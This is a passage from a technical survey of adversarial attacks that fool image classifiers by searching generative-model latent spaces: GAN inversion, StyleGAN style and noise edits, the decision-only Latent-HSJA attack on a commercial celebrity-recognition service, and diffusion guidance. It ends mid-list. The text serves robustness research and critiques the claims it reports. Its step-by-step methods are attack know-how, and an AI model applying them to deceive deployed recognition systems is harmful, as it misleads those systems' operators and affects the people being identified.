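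The classifier is part of the problem because it reacts to small flaws in generated images. On cars, averaging over several crops of the photograph gave 96.6% accuracy, and adding generated variations raised it to 96.9%. Accuracy reached 97.9% after Chai and colleagues also trained the classifier on generated images. On cats, a harder task with 12 classes, the variations helped only after such training. Some of that gain may reflect more varied training data, since accuracy on unaltered cat photographs also rose, from 92.3% to 93.2%. On ImageNet, inversion itself lowered accuracy so much that the generated variations helped little.

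## Searching the latent space of early image generators

The first latent searches predate StyleGAN and used ordinary GANs, whose training did not give each factor of variation its own coordinate. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, started from a real image and searched for the nearest latent code whose generated image changed the classifier's prediction. Song and colleagues (2018) instead started from a random code and a chosen class, and followed the classifier's gradient.

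### Sampling around an inverted image

Zhao and colleagues first train a Wasserstein GAN, a variant with a different loss that makes training more stable. They then train a second network, the inverter $e$, to turn images into codes for the finished generator $g$:

$$\min_e \; \mathbb{E}_x \|g(e(x)) - x\| + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_z \|z - e(g(z))\|.$$

The first term rewards codes from which the generator reproduces the training images. For the second, the program draws a random code, generates its picture and checks whether the inverter recovers the code. This keeps the inverter's output close to the Gaussian codes that the generator knows from training. The adversarial image for $x$ is then $g(z^*)$, where

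$$z^* = \arg\min_{\tilde z} \|\tilde z - e(x)\| \quad \text{such that} \quad f(g(\tilde z)) \ne f(x).$$

The search uses only the classifier's answers, so it also works on classifiers without gradients, such as a random forest, which takes a vote among decision trees. The simpler of two algorithms samples in growing shells:

1. Compute $e(x)$ and set the radius $r$ to 0.
2. Draw 5,000 random vectors with lengths between $r$ and $r + 0.01$, add each to $e(x)$, and classify the resulting pictures.
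3. If no answer has changed, raise $r$ by 0.01 and go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise, return the picture whose code is closest to $e(x)$.

To reach a distance of 1.61, the first algorithm generates and classifies 161 × 5,000 = 805,000 pictures. The second algorithm works inwards and is about four times faster. It samples a whole ball around $e(x)$, and whenever some pictures change the classifier's answer, it shrinks the ball to the distance of the closest one. If a round finds no such picture, it next samples only the outer half of the remaining range. Once that range is narrower than 0.01, it samples thin shells just inside the best distance so far, and stops after a fixed number of shells in a row contain no such picture. Both algorithms can miss a closer code, so the distance they return is an upper bound on the smallest one.

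### Digits, churches and towers

On MNIST's handwritten digits, Zhao and colleagues attacked a random forest with 90.45% test accuracy and LeNet, a small convolutional network with 98.71%. The changes were easy to describe, such as dimming the vertical stroke of a 5, which made LeNet misclassify it as a 3. Over 100 test images, the average distance to the adversarial code was 1.24 for the random forest and 1.61 for LeNet. Both distances are short, since two random codes in this 64-dimensional space are typically about 11 apart. The distance was larger for LeNet on 78% of the images, and across 80 classifiers of different sizes and training, average distance rose with accuracy. Zhao and colleagues propose using the distance to estimate a classifier's accuracy without labelled data.

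A weakness in the search condition is another reason to expect this correlation. The condition compares two of the classifier's outputs without checking the true class. If the classifier were perfect, the nearest code that changed its output would produce a different digit, and the classifier would be right to label it differently. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they assume small steps preserve the class, and that some images seem to belong to another class after large steps. Their pilot study, with 20 digits and 13 responses to each question, didn't test this assumption because participants weren't asked which digit they saw. Participants judged 88% of the images against the random forest and 71% of those against LeNet to look handwritten, and 78% of the time they found the changes more natural than those of the fast gradient sign method.

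The problem is clearer in photographs. Zhao and colleagues trained a generator on churches and towers at 64 × 64 pixels and attacked a classifier that told the two apart with only 71.3% accuracy. To change the classifier's prediction from "church" to "tower", the search sharpened the roof, narrowed the building or turned a tree into a tower. An image that now contains a tower may well deserve the new label.

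### The three loss terms of Song and colleagues

Song and colleagues avoid inversion by using an auxiliary classifier GAN (AC-GAN), which can generate images of a chosen class. Its generator $g(z, y)$ takes a class label $y$ along with the random code $z$. They train it with a discriminator and an auxiliary classifier $c$, which learns to predict the class of real and generated images. The generator is trained on feedback from both, so its images should look real and show class $y$.

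To make a picture that people see as class $y_s$ and the target classifier $f$ sees as $y_t$, the search draws a random code $z^0$ and adjusts $z$ from there by gradient descent on

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_0 + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_1 + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_2.$$

The first term is the attack itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_0 = -\log f(y_t \mid g(z, y_s)),$$

where $f(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the target classifier gives to class $y$. Without this term, the program would simply draw ordinary pictures of $y_s$ and find a mistake only by luck.

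The second keeps the code near its starting point:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \max\{|z_i - z_i^0| - \epsilon,\; 0\}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, a coordinate that moves by 0.08 adds nothing to this term, while one that moves by 0.3 adds $0.2/m$. Song and colleagues warn that without the term, the search might reach the same image for a class whatever code it starts from.

The third asks the auxiliary classifier to keep recognising the intended class:

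$$\mathcal{L}_2 = -\log c(y_s \mid g(z, y_s)).$$

Without this term, the easiest way to get $f$ to classify an image as a 3 may be to generate one that really looks like a 3. The term helps only if $c$ and $f$ make different mistakes, and Song and colleagues hypothesize that they do. *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) objects that requiring two classifiers to disagree makes the images worse.

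Song and colleagues did not test these reasons by comparing runs with and without each term. They set $\lambda_2 = 0$ for every attack on MNIST, so only the label given to the generator and the limit on $z$ kept the picture in its class.

If the classifier still doesn't give the wanted answer after 100 to 500 steps, the program draws a new $z^0$ and starts again, so every picture it returns fools the classifier. To find out what people see in these pictures, Song and colleagues showed each one to five paid workers, who chose a class or said it showed none. They then took the majority vote. On real MNIST digits, such votes matched the correct label 99.6% of the time.

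### Attacks on two certified defences

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within a given pixel distance can make the classifier misclassify a particular image. Song and colleagues attacked two such defences for MNIST, one by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang and one by Kolter and Wong. They made 1,000 pictures of each digit, counting any wrong answer as a success for the search. The table gives the percentage that people assigned to the intended digit:

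| Digit | Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang | Kolter and Wong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.8 | 94.2 |
| 1 | 48.3 | 57.3 |
| 2 | 86.7 | 92.2 |
| 3 | 93.7 | 94.0 |
| 4 | 94.7 | 93.7 |
| 5 | 85.7 | 89.6 |
| 6 | 93.4 | 95.7 |
| 7 | 80.8 | 81.4 |
| 8 | 96.8 | 96.3 |
| 9 | 95.0 | 93.5 |
| Overall | 86.6 | 88.8 |

The digit 1 stands out because the generator failed to draw a recognisable 1 in about half of these pictures, and the classifier may have been right to give another answer. A 1 is little more than a single stroke, so perhaps a small addition is enough to make it unrecognisable.

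Song and colleagues also have a theoretical argument that the classifier is usually the one at fault. For a matrix $W$ with $p$ inputs and $q$ outputs, whose entries are independent and no larger than $K$, they prove that with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\frac{1}{q}\max_{\|\Delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|W\Delta\|_1 \;\le\; \epsilon K p + 4\epsilon K \sqrt{\frac{p\,(p\ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{\delta})}{q}}.$$

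The left side is the largest average change in the outputs when no input moves by more than $\epsilon$. The bound is low for a network with few inputs and many outputs, such as a generator, and high for one with many inputs and few outputs, such as a classifier. A small step should therefore disrupt the classifier's output before the generator's. But the proof compares only upper bounds, and it assumes that the derivatives are independent random numbers, which is not true of trained networks. The results for the digit 1 also show how far a real generator can depart from this prediction.

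These percentages are far higher than the error rates the certificates allow. If no pixel value changes by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, pixel attacks can succeed on at most 35.0% of images against the first defence and 5.8% against the second. The results are consistent because each certificate covers a small ball around one existing image, and a newly generated digit need not lie in any of them. Song and colleagues therefore say that they have not broken the defences, which address a different threat. A NeurIPS reviewer of their paper still found the comparison "somewhat misleading" and asked for a clearer warning.

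The percentages also measure different things. The certified rate is an upper bound on the share of given images that an attacker could turn into errors. Of the pictures already known to fool the classifier, people accepted 88.8%. That figure doesn't measure how hard the classifier was to fool, because the program starts again after every failure.

Song and colleagues argue that their pictures look better than those made by PGD, a pixel attack, when it is strong enough to reach a similar success rate. People picked out the PGD digits made against the first defence 92.9% of the time and the generated digits 76.8% of the time. For the second defence, the figures were 87.6% and 78.2%. The generated digits were harder to spot, but people still did much better than chance.

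### House numbers, faces and transfer

Song and colleagues also attacked classifiers with adversarial training, this time demanding a particular wrong answer. Besides MNIST, they used SVHN, a set of house numbers from street photographs, and CelebA, a set of celebrity faces that the classifier sorted into male and female. In a second version of the attack, the program could also add a limited amount of optimised noise to the pixels. The limit was 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on the other two. The success rates of the latent search again count the pictures that people assigned to the intended class:

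| Dataset | Accuracy on real images | PGD success | Latent search | Latent search plus pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CelebA | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The PGD column shows how well each classifier resists small pixel changes, but it isn't a fair comparison, because PGD was restricted to a small ball around each image and any wrong label counted as a success.

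Song and colleagues tested whether images made against the MNIST classifier of Mądry and colleagues also fool other networks, using only images that people had approved. Without pixel noise, few transferred. The same network without adversarial training classified 95.1% of them correctly, compared with 99.5% of real digits. The certified defence of Raghunathan and colleagues did worst, falling from 95.8% to 77.1%. Most of these digits therefore exploit weaknesses of one particular network and aren't hard for machines to read in general. Adding noise made transfer stronger, and reduced the accuracy of Kolter and Wong's defence from 98.2% to 63.0%. But the noise limit of 0.3 is almost the same as the 0.31 at which people easily spotted PGD's changes, so part of this effect comes from the kind of pixel attack that latent search was meant to replace.

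All three datasets are simple, and Song and colleagues chose them partly because people can label them with little doubt. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) suggests that the results depend on this choice. It found that GANs kept the intended class well on MNIST and SVHN, producing up to seven times as many label-preserving images as other generators when the changes were large. GANs did worst on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where diffusion models kept the class more often, up to 32 times as often on CIFAR-10.

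### Training the generator to attack

Both searches start afresh for every picture. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AT-GAN*, instead change the generator's weights, so that almost any random code produces a picture that fools the target. They train an ordinary class-conditional GAN, make a copy of its generator, and continue training the copy $g_a$ on

$$\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_z\big[H(f(g_a(z,y)),\, y_t)\big] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_z\big\|g(z,y) + \rho - g_a(z,y)\big\|_2.$$

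The cross-entropy $H$ is small when the target classifier outputs the wrong label $y_t$. The second term keeps each image close to the one the original generator $g$ makes from the same code, apart from a little random noise $\rho$.

After training, the copy makes 1,000 adversarial digits in 0.2 seconds, while Song and colleagues' search needs at least two and a half minutes. Wang and colleagues report a 99.6% success rate against a CelebA network trained on PGD images, compared with 89.8% for their own run of Song and colleagues' method and 11.4% for PGD. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothes, Song and colleagues' method sometimes did better. Wang and colleagues judged realism from sample pictures and did not have people check the labels, so their success rates are weaker evidence than the human-checked ones.

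Part of the original argument for latent search also no longer applies to AT-GAN. When the generator's weights stay fixed, every image comes from a network trained to imitate real images. AT-GAN's copy of the generator has different weights, so it produces a different range of images. Only a penalty on pixel distance keeps that range close to the original, and latent search was supposed to avoid that measure.

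### What a step in Z changes

None of these methods lets the attacker decide what should change. A limit on $z$ restricts the length of the step, but any direction may combine several factors of variation. In one of Zhao and colleagues' pictures of the Eiffel Tower, the search turned a woman into a building and also narrowed the tower. The classifier then labeled the picture "church", and we can't tell from the picture alone which change was responsible. Poursaeed and colleagues note that even a slight movement in $z$ can alter a picture greatly or make it unrealistic. They also report that retraining on Song and colleagues' images lowered accuracy on real ones. They moved the search to StyleGAN, where an attacker can choose which layers to change.

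## Searching StyleGAN's styles and noise layer by layer

In StyleGAN, every layer has its own styles and noise, so an attacker can change some layers and leave the rest alone. Poursaeed and colleagues search over the styles, the noise, or both. The styles set the strength of each feature map, and the noise produces fine random detail. Their method follows the classifier's gradient, so it needs full access to the classifier. Latent-HSJA, an attack from 2022, searches StyleGAN's W+ space using only the classifier's predicted labels.

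### Signed steps on styles and noise

Write $s$ for the style values of all layers, $\eta$ for the noise that the network adds in them, and $g(s, \eta)$ for the resulting image. The attack usually starts from a generated image:

1. Draw a random $z$ and random noise, compute the styles $s^0$ and generate the image $g(s^0, \eta^0)$. Its intended class is $y$. A generator trained on bedrooms, for example, should draw a bedroom.
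2. Run the classifier on the image and compute the gradient of its loss with respect to $s$, $\eta$ or both.
3. Move every value one fixed step up or down, according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Generate the new image. If the classifier gets it wrong, stop. Otherwise go back to step 2.

In an untargeted attack, any wrong answer will do. One option is to raise the loss for the intended class:

$$s^{t+1} = s^t + \epsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_s L(g(s^t, \eta^t), y)\big), \qquad \eta^{t+1} = \eta^t + \delta\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\eta L(g(s^t, \eta^t), y)\big).$$

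Poursaeed and colleagues found another rule more effective. It takes the class $y_{\text{low}}$ that the classifier considers least likely for the starting image, and lowers the loss for that class:

$$s^{t+1} = s^t - \epsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_s L(g(s^t, \eta^t), y_{\text{low}})\big), \qquad \eta^{t+1} = \eta^t - \delta\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\eta L(g(s^t, \eta^t), y_{\text{low}})\big).$$

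A targeted attack demands a particular wrong class $y_{\text{target}}$ and uses the same rule with that class:

$$s^{t+1} = s^t - \epsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_s L(g(s^t, \eta^t), y_{\text{target}})\big), \qquad \eta^{t+1} = \eta^t - \delta\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\eta L(g(s^t, \eta^t), y_{\text{target}})\big).$$

The step size for styles is $\epsilon = 0.004$, or 0.005 for targeted attacks on scenes and objects. Ten steps of 0.004 move a style value by at most 0.04, or by 0.016 if seven steps go up and three go down. If a style's scale rises from 1 to 1.04, a position two standard deviations above its feature map's mean goes from 2 to 2.08. These changes are tiny, but the attack moves thousands of style values at once, each in the direction that helps it succeed.

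The method uses larger steps for the noise, 0.2 for scenes and objects and 0.1 for faces, so ten steps can move a noise value by up to 2 and 1, respectively. Styles and noise have different scales, so these numbers don't show which changes the picture more. Unlike PGD, the method has no projection step and sets no limit on the change in pixels. The image stays near its starting point only because the method takes few steps and keeps them small.

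The search can also start from a photograph, which the program first inverts by optimising both $s$ and $\eta$. Poursaeed and colleagues report that the reconstructions look accurate, especially for faces. But when Karras and colleagues optimised the noise freely, it ended up encoding parts of the picture, so a close reconstruction doesn't ensure that styles and noise still control the features they usually do.

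### How many steps the search needs

Poursaeed and colleagues attacked three classifiers. One sorted LSUN, a large collection of labelled photographs, into ten kinds of scene. For LSUN's cars and cats they used a network trained on ImageNet and grouped all its classes for cars and for cats. The third classified faces from CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 high-resolution celebrity photographs, as male or female. On 1,000 randomly selected images, the search needed the following number of steps (mean and standard deviation):

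| Dataset | Required answer | Changing styles | Changing noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN | Any wrong class | 6.8 ± 3.6 | 3.7 ± 1.8 |
| LSUN | A randomly chosen wrong class | 9.1 ± 4.2 | 4.5 ± 1.7 |
| CelebA-HQ | The other gender | 7.3 ± 3.0 | 6.2 ± 4.1 |

Changing the noise fooled the classifiers in fewer steps than changing the styles, although the different step sizes make the comparison rough. The noise has almost as many values as the finished image, so searching it is closer to a pixel attack. After several signed steps, the noise values are also no longer independent and random. Poursaeed and colleagues saw no high-frequency patterns like those pixel attacks leave, but they judged this by eye.

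### What the top, middle and bottom layers change

To control the kind of change, Poursaeed and colleagues divide the 18 layers into three groups of six. Changing the top six, which work at resolutions from 4 × 4 to 16 × 16, alters the large-scale content of the scene, such as the camera's viewpoint in a bedroom. The middle six (32 × 32 to 128 × 128) affect smaller objects and parts, and the bottom six (256 × 256 to 1024 × 1024) affect fine detail. In a later version of the work, *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), changes to layers 12 to 18 mostly affected colour.

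These groups differ from the coarse, middle and fine styles of Karras and colleagues. The top six layers include all the coarse styles and half of the middle ones, so on faces they can change pose, face shape and smaller facial features together. The middle six include the other half of the middle styles and some of the fine ones.

Changing the styles across all layers can recolour a scene, alter a pose, or add or remove objects. Noise changes are much subtler and often noticeable only in a close comparison with the original. When the search changes both, the styles usually have the larger effect.

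An attacker who restricts the search to the bottom six layers can be fairly sure that a mistake came from colour or fine detail. But the signed step changes every style value in the chosen layers at once. Wu and colleagues found single style values that control one attribute, such as an earring, but this search doesn't isolate them. If an attack on the top layers succeeds, the attacker still can't tell whether the pose or the face shape fooled the classifier.

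### Segmentation and object detection

The same search can attack a segmentation model, which assigns a class such as sky or road to every pixel. For this, Poursaeed and colleagues use a generator that turns a label map, a plan showing which class belongs where, into a realistic image. Its layers contain SPADE modules, which normalise each feature map and then apply

$$\gamma_i(p)\,\hat{x}_i(p) + \beta_i(p),$$

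where $\hat{x}_i(p)$ is the normalised value of map $i$ at position $p$. AdaIN uses one scale and one bias for a whole map. SPADE computes the modulation parameters $\gamma$ and $\beta$ from the label map, separately for each position, so the road and the sky can receive different values.

The program keeps the label map $m$ fixed and changes the modulation parameters in all layers to increase the segmentation model's loss:

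$$\gamma^{t+1} = \gamma^t + \epsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\gamma L(g(\gamma^t, \beta^t), m)\big),$$

and likewise for $\beta$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, ten steps move each parameter by at most 0.01. The target, DeepLab-v2, classified 67.9% of pixels correctly on clean images and 2.7% on the images after ten steps. Changing only $\gamma$ or only $\beta$ also caused large errors, although people could barely see the difference.

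Poursaeed and colleagues used the same method to attack RetinaNet, which draws a box around each object and names it. Ten steps lowered its average precision from 39.0 on clean images to 2.0. Average precision is a score from 0 to 100 for how well a model boxes and names objects.

The label map gives every pixel an intended class, which makes errors easy to count. But no human checked whether the altered images still matched their maps. $\gamma$ and $\beta$ have separate values at each position, so this search has many more variables than one over StyleGAN's styles, which leaves more room for changes that resemble pixel noise.

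### Two studies with human judges

For the LSUN images, Poursaeed and colleagues had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk label 2,400 style-based and 2,400 noise-based adversarial images, with 200 of each type for each of 12 classes (ten scenes, cars and cats). Three workers chose a class for each image, and the majority vote counted as its label. In a similar study, workers judged whether images were real or generated. That study added 2,400 photographs and 2,400 StyleGAN images that no attack had altered.

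| Images | Majority vote matched the intended class | Judged real |
|---|---|---|
| Generated, no attack | Not tested | 74.7% |
| Noise-based attack | 99.7% | 74.3% |
| Style-based attack | 98.7% | 70.8% |
| Both attacks together | 99.2% | Not reported |

The label results are much better than those of Song and colleagues, whose workers accepted less than 90% of the digits made against certified defences. But a kitchen or a car can change more than a digit and still be recognisable, since a kitchen with a different table is still a kitchen. In a few cases, style changes made an image unrecognisable or led workers to choose another class. The study also did not include faces, where an attack that removes a man's beard may change what people see.

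In the realism test, noise changes made almost no difference. Style changes lowered the share of images judged real by 3.9 percentage points. With 2,400 images in each group, that is about three standard errors, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The attack therefore makes images only slightly less realistic than ordinary StyleGAN images. The comparison with photographs is less clear because Poursaeed and colleagues don't report what share of real photographs workers judged real. If that share was near 100%, workers were detecting about a quarter of the generated images, but if it was near 75%, they couldn't tell generated images from photographs.

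### The test against randomized smoothing

Poursaeed and colleagues also tried their images on a certified defence. Randomized smoothing takes an ordinary classifier $f$, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Suppose $f$ gives the most common class with probability $p_A$ and the next with probability $p_B$. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change to the image with an $L_2$ length below

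$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is 0.64.

Poursaeed and colleagues tested a smoothed ResNet-50 network with $\sigma = 0.5$ on 400 style-based and 400 noise-based images of cars and cats. Its accuracy was 63.1% on clean images, 37.8% on the noise-based images and 21.7% on the style-based ones. They conclude that their attack breaks the defence.

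As with the defences that Song and colleagues attacked, the drop doesn't contradict the proof, because the certified balls are small. Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly, so the program estimates a lower bound from $n$ noisy copies. Even if all $n$ copies receive the same class, the largest radius it can certify is

$$R_{\max} = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(\alpha^{1/n}),$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of a false certificate. With the 100,000 copies and $\alpha = 0.001$ that Cohen and colleagues normally use, this is $3.8\sigma$, or 1.9 for $\sigma = 0.5$.

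On a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1, a distance of 1.9 is very small. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If every one of them rises by 2/255, a change in brightness that few people would notice, the distance is already

$$\frac{2}{255}\sqrt{150{,}528} = 3.0.$$

Recolouring a car or moving its outline changes many pixels by large amounts. Poursaeed and colleagues report large pixel distances between their original and adversarial images, even though the images look similar. These adversarial images lie outside the certified ball. Cohen and colleagues proved that the ball can't grow without further assumptions about $f$, because for any change longer than $R$, some classifier with the same $p_A$ and $p_B$ gives a different smoothed answer on the changed image. A certificate guarantees only that the answer is stable within the ball, so a wrong answer can receive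 a valid certificate.

Poursaeed and colleagues don't say explicitly which model they attacked to make these 800 images, but it was probably Inception-v3, the undefended ImageNet network they used for cars and cats elsewhere. Their search stops only when the attacked model is wrong, and its accuracy in their tables is 0% on the resulting images. If they had attacked the smoothed classifier directly, its accuracy should also have been 0%, so the test seems to measure how well the images transfer to a different, defended network. A direct attack would probably lower accuracy further. They also say that continuing the search after the first mistake gives stronger images.

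However, the comparison lacks a control. Poursaeed and colleagues don't say whether the clean images were photographs or unaltered StyleGAN images. If they were photographs, part of the drop could come from the generator, since Chai and colleagues found that classifiers are often less accurate on reconstructed photographs. Testing random style changes of the same size would show how much of the drop depends on the adversarial search.

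### Latent-HSJA: searching with decisions only

Online services don't usually reveal their gradients. Latent-HSJA, from Na, Ji and Kim's *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (2022), needs only the classifier's top predicted class. It adapts the pixel attack from Chen, Jordan and Wainwright's *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019).

The attacker chooses two photographs. The source shows the person whom the final image should resemble, and the target shows the person whom the classifier should name instead. An encoder called pSp turns both into codes in W+, $w_{\text{source}}$ and $w_{\text{target}}$. Na and colleagues rejected inversion by optimisation because it fits the photograph too closely and can make the attack fail. They rescale the numbers in each code to lie between 0 and 1. The search then looks for

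$$\min_w \|w - w_{\text{source}}\| \quad \text{such that} \quad f(g(w)) = y_{\text{target}}.$$

It starts at $w_{\text{target}}$, whose image the classifier already assigns to the target class, and repeats these steps:

1. Use binary search on the line from $w$ to $w_{\text{source}}$ to find a point just on the target class's side of the decision boundary. Make this point the new $w$.
2. In round $t$, draw $B = 100\sqrt{t}$ random directions $u_1, \dots, u_B$ of length 1. Classify the images of the nearby codes $w + r u_b$, where $r$ is small, and set $\phi_b = 1$ if the answer is the target class and $-1$ if it isn't.
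3. Estimate the direction that leads most directly into the target class's region:
$$v = \frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B} (\phi_b - \bar\phi)\, u_b,$$
where $\bar\phi$ is the average of the $\phi_b$.
4. Move $w$ along $v$ by $\|w - w_{\text{source}}\|/\sqrt{t}$. If the classifier no longer gives the target class, halve the step until it does.

A two-dimensional example shows why step 3 works. Suppose the boundary is a vertical line with the target class to its right, and the random directions are (0.6, 0.8), (0.6, −0.8), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8). The first two get $\phi = 1$ and the others get −1. In the sum, the vertical parts cancel and the horizontal parts add up, so $v$ points directly right. Step 4 moves the code away from the boundary, and the next binary search can then reach the boundary at a point closer to the source.

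Step 2 uses most of the queries, with 100 in the first round and 200 in the fourth. A budget of 20,000 queries allows about 40 rounds.

The estimate is more accurate in a smaller space. If the boundary is locally flat and $B$ is much smaller than the number of dimensions $d$, the cosine of the angle between $v$ and the true direction is about $\sqrt{2B/(\pi d)}$. For $B = 100$ this is 0.083 in W+ and 0.018 for the pixels of a 256 by 256 colour image, the input size of the classifiers in this experiment. Both estimates are poor, but the cosine in W+ is more than four times as large. Pixel attacks with a fixed target class start especially slowly. On ImageNet, Chen and colleagues reached a median $L_2$ distance of 72 after 1,000 queries, equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 47 on the scale from 0 to 255. After 20,000 queries the median distance was 11.

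### Results on faces and a commercial service

Na and colleagues trained one classifier to recognise 307 celebrities, with 87.8% accuracy, and another to recognise gender, with 98.6% accuracy. For each task they tested 100 images whose reconstructions kept the classifier's original answer. The search never leaves the target class, so its success rate is 100% by design, and the useful measure is how closely the result resembles the source. They used SIM, a similarity score based on a face-recognition network, for which higher is better, and LPIPS, a perceptual distance, for which lower is better. The results for recognising celebrities were:

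| Queries | SIM, pixel search | SIM, Latent-HSJA | LPIPS, pixel search | LPIPS, Latent-HSJA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.538 | 0.665 | 0.313 | 0.164 |
| 1,000 | 0.569 | 0.719 | 0.287 | 0.119 |
| 3,000 | 0.663 | 0.779 | 0.187 | 0.072 |
| 5,000 | 0.728 | 0.797 | 0.132 | 0.061 |
| 10,000 | 0.821 | 0.811 | 0.067 | 0.053 |
| 20,000 | 0.895 | 0.819 | 0.029 | 0.049 |

Latent-HSJA is clearly better up to 5,000 queries, while the pixel search still produces visibly noisy images. By 20,000 queries the pixel search is ahead on both measures. The latent search may level off because it has to alter the face itself, whereas the pixel search can make its changes as faint noise. Na and colleagues suggest starting with a latent search and finishing with a pixel search, but that would bring back the pixel noise.

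The scores also leave out the latent method's reconstruction error. They compare the pixel search's result with the original photograph, but Latent-HSJA's result with the reconstruction, $g(w_{\text{source}})$. No human judges checked whom the images showed. This matters because the search starts from the target person's face, so if it stops too early, the image may still show that person and the classifier would be right to name them. Na and colleagues found that a code very close to $w_{\text{source}}$ sometimes gave an unsuitable image.

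With Clarifai's permission, Na and colleagues also attacked its celebrity-recognition service, which can recognize more than 10,000 people. Five attacks of about 20,000 queries each gave an average SIM of 0.694 and an LPIPS of 0.125, similar to what Latent-HSJA reached against their own classifier after 1,000 queries. At Clarifai's price of $0.001 per query, each attack would cost about $20. They say earlier realistic attacks of this type needed hundreds of thousands of queries. They conclude that the service is more robust than their own classifier, but five pairs of faces are little evidence for that.

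An attacker may not need a photograph of the target person. Na and colleagues classified random StyleGAN faces until they found some that the classifier assigned to each celebrity. Using a generator trained on FFHQ, they found faces assigned to 305 of the 307 celebrities in 80,000 queries, and for 200 of them the classifier was more than 90% confident. The classifier has to assign one of its 307 names to every face, which makes the count of 305 less surprising. Some of these random faces may resemble the celebrity, so Na and colleagues treat them only as possible starting points for the attack.

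## Adversarial search with diffusion models

StyleGAN makes an image in one pass from its styles and noise, whereas a diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it gradually, so an adversarial search can intervene at many steps. Diffusion models also handle varied image collections such as ImageNet, where StyleGAN2 did poorly, and newer latent attacks mostly use them. However, the variables these attacks change are not separate controls like StyleGAN's style values.

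### Four places to search

The network learns from mixtures of a photograph $x_0$ and Gaussian noise $\eta$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1 - a_t}\,\eta.$$

The number $a_t$ falls from nearly 1 at the first noise level to nearly 0 at the last, $T$. At $a_t = 0.25$, every pixel value of the photograph has shrunk to half, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.87. Its estimate of the noise, $\hat\eta$, depends on $x_t$, the level $t$ and a condition $c$ such as a class label or a prompt. Solving the equation for $x_0$ turns this into an estimate of the clean image, which is available at every step:

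$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1 - a_t}\,\hat\eta}{\sqrt{a_t}}.$$

In place of StyleGAN's $z$, a search can change

- the starting noise $x_T$,
- the intermediate states $x_{T-1}, \dots, x_1$,
- the latent image of an autoencoder, if the model has one (Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, compresses an image, denoises the compressed version and decodes the result), or
- the text embedding, the list of vectors that represents the prompt.

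### Adding a classifier's gradient to a denoising step

In the standard sampler, $x_{t-1}$ is a random draw from a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma_t$ and mean

$$\mu_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1 - \alpha_t}{\sqrt{1 - a_t}}\,\hat\eta\right), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{a_t}{a_{t-1}}.$$

Suppose we also want the classifier $f$ to give the answer $y_{\text{target}}$. By Bayes' rule, the new distribution is proportional to the old one times the probability of that answer. Its logarithm is

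$$-\frac{\|x_{t-1} - \mu_t\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + \log f(y_{\text{target}} \mid x_{t-1}) + \text{constant}.$$

If $\sigma_t$ is small, $x_{t-1}$ lies close to $\mu_t$, and we can replace the second term by its linear approximation there, $g^\top(x_{t-1} - \mu_t)$ plus a constant, where $g$ is the gradient of $\log f(y_{\text{target}} \mid x)$ at $x = \mu_t$. Completing the square gives

$$-\frac{\|x_{t-1} - (\mu_t + \sigma_t^2 g)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + \text{constant}.$$

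This is a Gaussian with the same spread and a mean shifted by $\sigma_t^2 g$. For a pixel with a mean of 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.1 and a gradient of 2, the new mean is 0.52.

*Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) used this step to generate images of a chosen class, with a classifier trained on noisy images. An attacker instead uses the classifier under attack and steers the image toward a wrong class. Most classifiers are trained only on clean images, so their gradients on the noisy early states may be uninformative. Attacks avoid this problem by classifying $\hat x_0$ instead of $x_t$, or by not guiding the early steps.

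### ScoreAdv

Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, attack with a ready-made diffusion model that OpenAI trained on ImageNet. Their program makes an image that should show class $y$ but that the classifier assigns to $y_{\text{target}}$:

1. Draw the starting noise $x_T$.
2. Denoise by one step with guidance towards $y$. The program runs the network with and without the label and exaggerates the difference, using $(1 + s_c)\,\hat\eta(x_t, y) - s_c\,\hat\eta(x_t)$ as the noise estimate. Call the result $\bar x_{t-1}$.
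3. Move it towards the wrong class:
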